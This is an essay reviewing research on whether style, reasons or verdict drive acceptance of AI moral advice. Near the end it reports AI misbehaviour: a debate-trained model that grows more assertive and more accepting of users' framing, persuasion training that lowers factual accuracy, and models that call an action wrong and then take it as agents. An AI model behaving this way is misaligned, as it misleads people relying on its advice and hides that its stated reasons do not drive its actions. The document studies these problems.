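Suppose that half of all arguments are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones are polished but only 40% of the flawed ones are. Polished sound arguments then make up 40% of the total and polished flawed ones 20%, so the probability that a polished argument is sound is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67. A reader who accepted every polished argument and rejected all the others, without examining the reasons, would be right 70% of the time and have a d′ of 1.09.

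A language model can polish a flawed argument as easily as a sound one. If it polishes 95% of both kinds, the probability that a polished argument is sound falls back to 0.50, and polish no longer helps the reader tell sound arguments from flawed ones. The table also includes a case in which people and a machine each write half of the arguments and the reader cannot tell who wrote which.

| Source of the arguments | Polished share of sound ones | Polished share of flawed ones | Chance that a polished one is sound | Chance that an unpolished one is sound |
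|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Machine | 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half people, half machine | 87.5% | 67.5% | 0.56 | 0.28 |

A reader who still accepts any polished argument will now accept 95% of the machine's flawed arguments and the same share of its sound ones (d′ = 0). When machine and human arguments are mixed and the reader cannot tell which are which, polish also becomes less useful for judging the human ones.

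A machine's arguments could still be mostly sound given these figures. If 80% of them were sound, a reader who trusted them all would be right 80% of the time, but polish would not help the reader identify the flawed 20%. Whether real models polish sound and flawed moral arguments equally would have to be tested separately.

*Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a similar argument by Andrew Maynard. Maynard calls an AI's fluency an "honest non-signal" because the fluency is real but doesn't indicate understanding the way a person's often does. He also thinks people look for reasons to doubt a message and provisionally accept it if they find none. A fluent, friendly chatbot with no visible agenda gives them few such reasons, so they may never examine its argument.

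A polished argument may also lead readers to stop examining it too soon. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have investigated a matter enough, so anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get them to stop early. The polished laptop argument includes the line "three short steps settle it", which encourages the reader to stop before asking how accepting a policy became consent to something else.

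Mercier and Sperber can accept much of this. They claim that people judge arguments well for a given amount of effort, and these objections concern whether people make the effort. But if readers often don't, Sperber's account of honesty is less reassuring. If vigilant listeners help keep speakers honest, readers who stop checking also remove some of the pressure on a source to argue well.

### Judgment first, reasons afterwards

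*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister in college. They sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately call this wrong and then search for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the pair will suffer emotionally, although the story rules that out. Many eventually say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt calls this being "morally dumbfounded".

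Haidt concludes that quick intuitions usually cause moral judgments, and that reasoning follows when people need to justify those judgments. He defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad but no awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort. Haidt compares people who reason about a moral question to lawyers building a case for a client, though they may think of themselves as judges.

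His social intuitionist model has six links, which the laptop case can illustrate:

1. Intuitive judgment: an employee hears that the manager may read private messages and instantly feels that this is wrong.
2. Post hoc reasoning: she searches for arguments to support that judgment.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she presents the arguments to a colleague. If they persuade him, it is because they trigger a new intuition.
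4. Social persuasion: another colleague learns that his friends object, and begins to object too, without hearing any reasons.
5. Reasoned judgment: someone follows an argument to a conclusion that overrides their first reaction.
6. Private reflection: someone imagines being the friend who wrote the messages, and this produces an intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment. He expects reasoned judgment mainly when the initial intuition is weak and the person has spare mental capacity. He offers the model only as a plausible alternative.

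Part of Haidt's evidence comes from a study with Koller and Dias (1993), in which Americans and Brazilians judged offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. Their feelings about the acts predicted their judgments better than their claims about harm did.

On this model, most polish has little effect on the reader's judgment. "Plainly", the numbered steps and the Latin may make the reasons look better, but the reasons seldom produce the judgment. Vivid writing could matter more. A sentence that asked the reader to picture the manager reading about a friend's illness might trigger a new intuition. But it would do more than polish the laptop argument, because it would bring in one of the people the argument ignores.

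### Advice as a way out of a hard choice

Haidt's social persuasion link concerns friends, allies and acquaintances, so it does not clearly explain why anyone would adopt a chatbot's verdict. *Justification optional* suggests that people may do so because advice offers an easy escape from a moral dilemma. Someone torn between two bad options wants to stop deliberating, and a clear recommendation lets them stop. This might explain a puzzle raised in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), an earlier version of the same research: people follow a chatbot's moral advice although a program without moral convictions has nothing to recommend it as an adviser. The idea that advice brings relief came from an experiment in which people followed advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them.

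If people mainly want relief, eloquence should matter even less than it does in Haidt's model. A bare "yes, you may" ends the deliberation as well as a polished essay does, and an eloquent, balanced answer that leaves the choice open provides no relief. Tone might still matter, because hesitant advice could leave the reader torn.

People who take only the verdict may still like eloquent reasons. For example, a manager who has to defend a decision to staff will find a polished argument useful. Eloquence could therefore raise ratings of an argument without changing what people accept. Similarly, research on the seductive allure effect found that irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction with explanations more than it raised agreement.

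### Objections to the verdict view

Haidt's examples favour his theory because incest and misuse of the flag provoke strong reactions, whereas people are more likely to seek advice when their reactions are weak or conflicting. Haidt leaves the most room for reasoning in those cases, but if the relief explanation is right, people who feel torn will be especially keen to stop thinking. Evidence about hard dilemmas could therefore support one version of the verdict view and count against the other.

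Some of Haidt's evidence is also open to an objection he makes against others. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) found that people who condemned acts such as abortion tended to cite harmful consequences. Haidt points out that this correlation does not show that beliefs about harm cause the judgment. But his finding that feelings predict judgments is a correlation too, and people may feel disgusted by an act partly because they judge it to be wrong. Participants who cannot state a reason may still have one. For example, they may sense that a rule against incest works only if couples cannot make exceptions for themselves.

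Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* examines Haidt's claim that private moral reasoning is biased and only justifies what intuition has decided. One problem for this claim is that a quick reaction can result from earlier thought. A doctor who has spent years thinking about consent may see at once what is wrong with the laptop argument, so the speed of a reaction does not show that reasons played no part in it.

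People also don't accept every verdict they are given. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants accepted Claude's answer almost twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong. But many participants probably knew something about the answers, and readers of moral advice may have less knowledge to check the advice against.

### What would tell the views apart

Mercier and Sperber agree with Haidt that people often reason to defend what they already think. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, they say his theory fits well with studies in which a bad smell or tiredness affected moral judgments. They disagree with him about why another person's argument sometimes changes a reader's mind. Mercier and Sperber would expect the quality of the argument to matter, while Haidt would expect an argument to work by triggering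 a new feeling. To test this, researchers would have to compare sound and flawed arguments that support the same verdict and arouse similar feelings.

Researchers could write a plain and a polished version of each argument, and give some readers a few seconds and others as long as they like. Time matters because weighing reasons takes effort, while adopting a verdict takes almost none. Haidt's model implies that people will spend much of any extra time finding support for the judgment they have already made.

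The table shows how many readers each view predicts will accept the verdict. Its middle column describes readers who treat polish as a sign of quality until they have the time or motive to look further. The same person might rely on polish when reading one argument and weigh the reasons in another.

| What the researchers change | Readers weigh the reasons | Readers use polish as a cue | Readers take the verdict |
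|---|---|---|---|
| They add polish and keep the reasons the same | Little change, though a clear layout may make flaws easier to find | Readers accept more arguments, both sound and flawed: c falls and d′ stays about the same | Little change, though readers may rate the argument more highly |
| They replace a flawed argument with a sound one for the same verdict | Acceptance rises, especially among readers who doubted the verdict | Little change while readers judge only by polish | Little change |
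| They give readers more time | d′ rises, especially among readers who doubted the verdict | Polish matters less and d′ rises, provided readers use the time to examine the reasons | Little change, unless readers imagine someone else's position and form a new intuition |

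## What moves readers of AI moral advice: style, content or the verdict

People often rate moral writing by AI at least as highly as moral writing by other people. The first studies to show this compared whole answers, so readers could have been responding to the style, the reasons or the verdict. Later experiments tried to change one of these at a time, with mixed success.

### How readers rated AI and human moral writing

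In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions about social dilemmas from ten well-known advice columns. They showed each of 404 people one question with two replies, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to compare short explanations of why an act was or was not wrong. The ten acts ranged from holding a man at gunpoint to eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. For each act, an undergraduate had written one explanation and GPT-4 had written the other, but participants did not yet know that a machine was involved. The researchers used the best-rated answers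 from a class of 68 students, but took GPT-4's first answer each time.

Participants said which writer seemed more intelligent, virtuous, trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. Scores for each quality could run from −10, if GPT-4 won all ten comparisons, to +10, if the students did. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement and 0 for compassion, and −1.40 for all ten qualities together. Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, on the basis of this calculation for the 286 people they analysed:

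r = z / √N = −10.88 / √286 = −0.64

where z comes from a test that ranks participants' scores. An r of this size mainly shows that most people leaned the same way. They did not lean far, since a median of −1.40 means that GPT-4 won only one or two more comparisons out of ten than the students did.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than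 Appiah, which could explain some but not all of its advantage.

Neither design can show what readers were responding to. One pair of responses that Aharoni and colleagues used is about a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student objected that he had robbed "a hard-working person", although the scenario mentions no job. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy. GPT-4's answer is more formal, but it also names a right and invents nothing about the victim, so a reader could prefer it for its style or its content.

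The researchers removed some differences in style. They corrected the grammar of both sets of passages and capped the length of GPT-4's, which still averaged 405 characters against the students' 324. They also deleted phrases such as "In my opinion". Nearly all of GPT-4's answers had opened with such a phrase, so the deletions may have made GPT-4 sound surer than it would have in ordinary use.

A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already conceded that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to infer what a writer means. The ratings are also weak evidence of persuasion, since few readers needed convincing that armed robbery is wrong, and a reader can admire an explanation of something they already believe.

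### GPT-4 writing like a newspaper columnist

One way to separate style from content is to have the machine copy the human's style. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, also compared GPT-4 with Appiah. According to the published version, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. GPT-4's replies were similar to Appiah's in layout and length, averaging 323 words to his 343. All 20 dilemmas had appeared after GPT-4's release, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training.

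The 187 participants included online workers, business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy. Those who rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice, without knowing who wrote them, scored GPT-4's 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, which was not a significant difference (d = 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). Those who saw both replies to a dilemma chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Most of that preference came from the online workers, who chose it 59.6% of the time. The figures for the experts (55.5%) and the business students (51.3%) were too close to 50% to rule out chance.

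GPT-4's usual style therefore can't be the whole reason people rate its moral advice highly, because the advice did about as well in someone else's style. The two studies used different models, dilemmas and rating questions, so we can't conclude that matching the style removed the slight lead that Dillion and colleagues found.

Specifying length and layout and providing one sample reply also leaves much of style uncontrolled, including warmth and certainty. Even a perfect imitation would have given GPT-4 the polish of a practised columnist, so readers could have rated both writers highly for their prose, whatever the quality of their reasons. Meincke and colleagues accept that their participants judged the substance and the writing together.

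### Shorter answers with spelling mistakes

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, instead made the AI's writing rougher. They first gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Each response was a yes or no with a short justification. New groups of 76 or 77 readers then saw about 45 responses each. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The researchers averaged the last two answers into one agreement score.

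Readers agreed more with people than with the AI on choices with no moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer (d = 0.58). They agreed more with the AI on "personal" dilemmas, where someone must do serious harm directly (d = 0.49). In the best-known example, the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications to sound human by shortening and simplifying them and adding occasional typos. With these versions, 77 new readers showed no significant preference between human and AI responses to the personal dilemmas (d = 0.10). So the earlier preference seems to have come from polish. Yet across individual responses, length and typos predicted only whether readers thought a person had written the text, not whether they agreed with it.

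Style may have mattered, but the comparison of individual responses may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. The rewriting changed vocabulary and tone as well as length and typos. Opposite effects could also have cancelled out. Readers preferred the AI's longer texts in the hardest dilemmas and the shorter human ones in trivial cases, and Garcia and colleagues do not report the analysis of length separately for each kind of scenario.

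The other possibility is that the rewriting removed some of the reasons. The instructions required GPT-3.5 to keep the meaning, but also to avoid abstract concepts and stay under 120 characters. One original answer from davinci-002 included the argument that human life is inherently valuable and that nobody should have to sacrifice one life for others. The sentence with that argument is about 140 characters long, and inherent value is an abstract concept. If the absence of reasons like this one affected readers, they were responding to content.

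Garcia and colleagues write that linguistic quality probably influences how acceptable readers find a moral judgment, but also that readers' guesses about its source explain the pattern better than a direct response to linguistic quality does.

The result also needs less explaining than it seems to, because only davinci-002's texts were rewritten, and readers' preference for the originals had not been significant either (d = 0.31). Readers clearly preferred davinci-003's texts (d = 0.67), but these were not rewritten. The test that found a difference in the personal dilemmas compared all three sets of responses, so it may have detected a difference between the two models.

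Davinci-003's verdicts could explain its advantage even if style had no effect. In the personal dilemmas, it rejected the harmful act more often than the human writers did, and most people reject such acts. Half of the agreement score came from the yes-or-no verdict, so a model could score well just by giving the popular answer. Agreement also tended to be higher for justifications containing the word "murder" and lower for those containing "lives" or "save". Garcia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of models that later ones have far surpassed.

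### Advice with the argument removed

If readers are influenced only by the verdict, removing the argument should make no difference. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports a test of this using the footbridge dilemma. In May 2023, participants read a short exchange in which someone asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and the reply advised either for or against it. Some participants saw the reply with its argument, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers also attributed the reply to ChatGPT for some participants and to a "moral advisor" for others.

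ChatGPT had in fact written all the advice in December 2022, for an earlier study called *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. Some of its answers recommended the sacrifice and others opposed it, depending on small changes in the question's wording. The new analysis covers the 1,269 people who later remembered both who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many of them thought it right to push the man.

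| Named source | Argument | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The recommendation had a very large effect, but adding an argument made no significant difference. In all four rows, advice without an argument was about as influential as advice with one, or more so. For ChatGPT's advice to push, with about 170 people in each group, the rough 95% interval for the argument's effect runs from 16 points lower to 2 points higher, so the argument is unlikely to have made the advice much more influential.

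Removing the argument also removed most of the prose, so the comparison was between a polished paragraph and one plain sentence. The paragraph did no better, which counts against both the view that style moves readers and the view that they weigh reasons. The prose may have attracted readers while a weak argument put them off, but the results give no evidence of this.

One defense of readers is that the argument was redundant. The description of the dilemma already includes the main reason to push the man, which is that his death would save five people, so anyone told only to push him can see why. The experiment shows that readers did not need ChatGPT to repeat a familiar reason, but an unfamiliar one might still have changed their minds.

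The experiment may also overstate the influence of advice, because it left out people who misremembered the recommendation and may have paid it less attention. No group judged the dilemma without advice. Since most people ordinarily say that the man should not be pushed, the advice to push probably accounts for more of the gap than the advice against it.

### Why following advice may make it seem plausible

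Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one. The ratings for the moral advisor's advice were 3.76 and 3.12.

The researchers then looked only at participants who had followed the advice. These people rated the advice as more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT than when the same words were attributed to a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 with an argument, and 3.49 against 3.13 without). But they rated ChatGPT lower on moral authority (2.79 against 3.19 with an argument, and 2.29 against 2.83 without).

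The researchers explain this as rationalisation, in line with Haidt's social intuitionist model. People who have followed a chatbot's advice can't easily point to its authority, as they could with a moral advisor, so they may decide instead that the advice was convincing.

But looking only at followers weakens this explanation. The researchers argue that random assignment should have made the ChatGPT and moral advisor groups alike. It did so for all participants, but not necessarily for those who followed the advice. People who distrust chatbots may follow one only when its advice strikes them as especially plausible. ChatGPT's followers would then give higher plausibility ratings even if they judged the advice before deciding whether to follow it and rationalised nothing.

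### Good reasons, filler and nonsense

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied the same question using everyday dilemmas and a newer model, GPT-4o. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. In their third study, 663 people first marked what the seller should do on a slider from −50, the selfish option, to 50, the altruistic one. They then asked an AI about other problems and received sensible answers. Finally, the AI advised them on the original dilemma, always favouring the selfish option, and they answered again.

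The advice came in three versions of similar length. One gave ordinary reasons for selling online, such as what the extra $100 could buy. Another recommended selling online but then only restated the dilemma in neutral terms. The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

Reasons again added little. Across the groups that saw ordinary reasons or filler, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9, with no significant difference between the groups. The filler moved people 6.94 points towards the selfish option, and the ordinary reasons moved them about 10 points if the groups were equal in size. The published statistics imply a rough 95% interval of −1 to 7 points for the difference, so the reasons may have helped somewhat. This is weaker evidence than the footbridge experiment that arguments have no effect, but here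 both versions were equally long.

The absurd reasons backfired, moving people 6.93 points towards the altruistic option. They were written in fluent, grammatical sentences, and the passage called selling online "definitely the best option". Fluency and a confident tone did not hide a flaw this obvious. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the reversal and advise caution about it, but even if the reversal is not real, the absurd version failed to persuade.

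They conclude that people follow AI moral advice if it "seems good enough". On this account, readers look over the justification for signs that something is wrong and, if they find none, move towards the recommendation, whether or not it comes with reasons. Polished writing could help advice pass this quick check, although the plain retelling of the dilemma passed it too.

The "good" reasons in this study were not especially good. The main reason to sell to the uncle is the seller's promise, but the advice leaves it out, and its only point about the uncle is that he will probably understand. The argument about reading employees' messages similarly leaves out the friends who wrote many of them. The filler does include the agreement with the uncle, as well as the $300 offer, from which a reader can work out the case for selling online.

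The study compared an argument that left out an important consideration, a recommendation without an argument and a ridiculous argument. Readers noticed that the ridiculous argument was nonsense, but the incomplete argument persuaded them about as much as the recommendation alone. The study does not show whether a sound argument would have persuaded them more than a subtly flawed one.

### Distrust of AI moral advisers

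People say they distrust machines on moral questions. Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at 2.38 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, even though most had just preferred GPT-4's moral explanations without knowing their source. Landes and colleagues cite research by Myers and Everett (2025) in which people trusted human moral advisers more than AI advisers that gave the same advice.

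This distrust is strongest before people have read any advice. Meincke and colleagues gave 642 people five of the newspaper dilemmas each. Those who chose an adviser without seeing any advice preferred ChatGPT to a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both replies judged GPT-4's more useful in 46.8% of cases when the sources were named and 53.7% when they were hidden.

Comparing the last two figures is a fair test of the label, because everything else was the same. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's figure by about seven percentage points. The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, may not mean that reading good advice overcomes distrust, because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which advice was more useful. A person could find the AI's reply more useful and still prefer to ask a human.

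For four of the 20 dilemmas, however, people who had read both GPT-4's and Appiah's replies chose GPT-4 less often than people who had read neither. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah had given clear directions in these cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This fits the idea that people want advice to end their deliberation. But if the relief explanation is right, the preference for clear directions should be strongest in distressing dilemmas, and these four were among the milder ones, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. Neither point is strong, because both rest on only four cases picked out after the fact.

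Readers in the study by Garcia and colleagues also agreed less with responses they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. The gap was clear for choices with no moral stakes (d = 0.67) and for personal dilemmas (d = 0.50). Garcia and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards humans. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so readers may instead have concluded that an AI wrote a response because they disliked its justification.

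When researchers randomly assign the label saying who wrote the advice, it has little effect on moral judgments. In their first study, Landes and colleagues showed 189 people advice written by GPT-4o and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a supposed doctor of philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and the name made no significant difference. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also trusted him more when the advice was altruistic, but not when it was selfish.

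Even a bad track record made no detectable difference to how much an AI's moral advice influenced people. In the second study, 490 people asked an AI about problems they chose before it advised them on a moral dilemma. The researchers had instructed it to give some of them useless answers. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version −33.4 and the useful one 38.0. Both groups then read the same moral advice, written earlier by GPT-4o, and it influenced them to a similar degree.

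This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow a chatbot because they take it for an expert. It also contrasts with the experiment in which a confident witness lost credibility after a mistake, perhaps because the researchers measured different things. The useless AI lost credibility too, and participants said they would be less willing to follow it, but when its advice looked sensible, it still shifted their judgments about the dilemma.

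### What each view can claim

The best evidence that style moves readers comes from ratings. Readers preferred AI moral writing to human writing when both style and content differed, and they rated the two equally useful when GPT-4 imitated a columnist. But no experiment here changed the style while keeping the reasons and the verdict the same. The closest attempt, by Garcia and colleagues, probably cut some of the reasons along with the long words. When researchers measured moral judgments directly, an extra paragraph of fluent argument did not make advice more influential.

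Mercier and Sperber can point out that readers rejected the absurd advice, although it was confidently worded and as long as the other versions. The defence that readers supplied familiar reasons themselves also applies to the laptop sale. That defence would be less convincing if a recommendation without reasons worked equally well when the supporting reason was new to the reader.

The evidence most directly supports the view that readers follow the verdict, since changing the recommendation changed people's judgments while adding an argument made little difference. But this does not establish Haidt's explanation, because these participants followed an unfamiliar machine rather than friends or allies. In one study, the machine had just given them ridiculous advice. The relief explanation is also hard to apply to the everyday dilemmas. Selling a laptop to an uncle is not an agonising choice,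 yet the recommendation with filler still moved people.

None of the experiments measured sensitivity (d′) or acceptance bias (c), because none paired sound arguments with subtly flawed ones for the same verdict. All the AI texts came from models OpenAI had released by August 2024. Stronger models may give better reasons, or ones readers have not thought of, and these could affect judgments in ways that familiar reasons did not.

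If readers mostly adopt the verdict, they also adopt any bias in how models reach it. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" rather than "yes" even when the situations were logically identical. A manager who asks "May I read the messages?" and gets a "no" will leave them alone, but one who asks "Would it be wrong to read them?" and gets the same answer has permission to read them.

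## Whether polish still tracks quality in AI moral arguments

Trusting polish is reasonable only if sound arguments tend to be more polished than flawed ones. This could be true of AI arguments if a model wrote more smoothly or confidently when it had better reasons, or if the models that sounded best also reasoned best.

Scientific papers show how such a cue can fail. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used a statistical detector to flag papers probably written with a language model's help. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among the unflagged papers, but a lower chance among the flagged ones. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243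 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

The detector makes mistakes, and researchers with weaker results may have relied on AI more. Complexity is also an odd kind of polish, since it makes text harder to read. But the reversal suggests that a cue readers had some reason to trust can mislead them once anyone can produce it without effort. The evidence about moral arguments is less direct.

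### Training a model to win arguments

Developers might try to restore the link between polish and quality by rewarding a model for good arguments, hoping that a model that argues better will also judge better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested this on a small version of the company's Gemma 4 model.

They wanted dilemmas that left no room for an easy compromise. A larger Gemma model found 185 conflicts of duty in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into formal logic. A logic solver then checked that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 conflicts passed. Training on each one went as follows:

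1. The small model received the dilemma with one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and wrote eight answers.
2. The same model compared the answers in pairs. It considered 15 aspects of quality, including whether the premises supported the conclusion and whether the argument would persuade its audience, and then picked an overall winner.
3. It judged each of the 28 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
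4. A formula turned the wins and ties into a strength score for each answer.
5. Training made the stronger answers more likely in future and the weaker ones less likely.

The formula for the strength scores is

P(i beats j) = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> + ν × e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>)

where s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub> are the strengths of two answers and ν, which is greater than 1, leaves room for ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 2, each wins a third of the time and they tie a third of the time. Because AI judges tend to favour long answers, the researchers subtracted a penalty from answers that were longer than the others in their group of eight. They then compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven, and training favoured the answers that came out ahead.

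The method depends on the model being a competent judge. The researchers checked this on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had already rated for quality. The model made no consistent choice for about a third of the pairs. For the rest, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when people's preference was strongest.

An AI judge that agrees with human raters may share their weakness for polish, so agreement is only partly reassuring. AI judges may even be more swayed by polish than people are. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) compared scores for 99,277 journal articles and found that, in many subjects, long and complex abstracts were more strongly associated with high scores from ChatGPT than with high scores from experts. However, the expert scores were for whole departments, which could have weakened their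 association with the style of individual abstracts.

### More "must", no better judgment

Between the model's first and second passes through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, the typical spread between answers. Much of this rise came with longer answers, and after adjusting for length, it was 0.26 standard deviations. "Because" and "though" became rarer, while words such as "thus" became more common. Of the wording features the researchers tracked, "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with winning. Ordinary training may already push models in this direction, since human raters tend to reject hedged answers.

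The researchers then gave the model three tests that had played no part in its training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flipped when the options changed order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing, as scored by the model itself | 5.2% | 7.5% |
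| Replies that accepted the user's framing, as scored by a larger Gemma model | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Fables for which the model picked the right moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model gave more direct verdicts and was more consistent when asked the same question twice. But it did not become more independent of the person asking. In over 40% of the conflicts, it still sided with whichever party told the story. It also accepted users' framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables.

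The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to give one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one the user supplied. A manager might ask, "Staff agreed to the laptop policy, so may I read their messages?", assuming that accepting the policy counts as consent. A model trained this way could build a firm, well-ordered argument on that premise without checking what the staff had agreed to.

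On the model's own answers, the judge's overall preferences followed its ratings for logic more closely than its ratings for rhetoric. They followed most closely its ratings for how well an answer helped to resolve the issue and dealt with objections. The same model gave all these ratings, so they don't prove that the winning answers had better logic. But they do suggest that the judge wasn't simply rewarding empty rhetoric, and that a judge can select for substance and still fail to improve the verdicts.

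The researchers trained one small model and ran each version of the training only once, though the pattern recurred in two variations, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones. The larger model that rescored the replies belongs to the same family. It confirmed the direction of the change in framing, but the two models often disagreed about individual replies. No person assessed the trained model's arguments, and none of the tests counted missing steps or shifted meanings. The results show that a model can learn to argue more firmly without judging better, but they don't show that its arguments became more flawed.

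Training models to persuade appears to have a clearer downside. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that training methods that made models more persuasive about politics also made their claims less accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. These results suggest that the number of factual claims in an argument is a poor sign of its accuracy, even though a large number may make the argument look careful.

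### Mature reasons, different choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that could save his wife. AI judges sorted the more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest ones abstract principles. The judges placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, which account for roughly 20% of typical human reasoning.

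The models' average stages differed little, ranging from 5.00 to 6.00, and even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17. If small and large models alike write about rights, dignity and universal principles, that language can't help a reader tell which of them reasons well.

The study also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage. This mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least in the largest models trained for reasoning. It was not general, since reasons and choices were strongly associated across all the models (Cramér's V = 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

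The idea of a lower-stage choice is also questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, and someone at any stage might argue for or against stealing the drug. The researchers also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to say. The AI judges have had similar training and may mistake the vocabulary of principle for principled reasoning. This problem affects the 86% figure too, but the lack of variation between models is still a reason not to rely on such vocabulary.

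*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the mismatch between a model's moral judgments and its actions. It asks a model to judge a situation as an observer, then puts the model into the same situation as an agent and records what it does. A model can call an action wrong and then take it. According to the paper's subtitle, post-training determines whether models act on their own moral judgment. Post-training is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

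A mismatch means that readers cannot assume a model's stated reasons led to its verdict, so they have to check whether those reasons support it. The argument may still be sound, just as a habitual liar can give a good argument against lying.

### The same conflict, told differently

If a model's reasons support its verdict, the verdict should stay the same when the wording changes but the facts don't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. A model rewrote the posts in various ways, and four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault.

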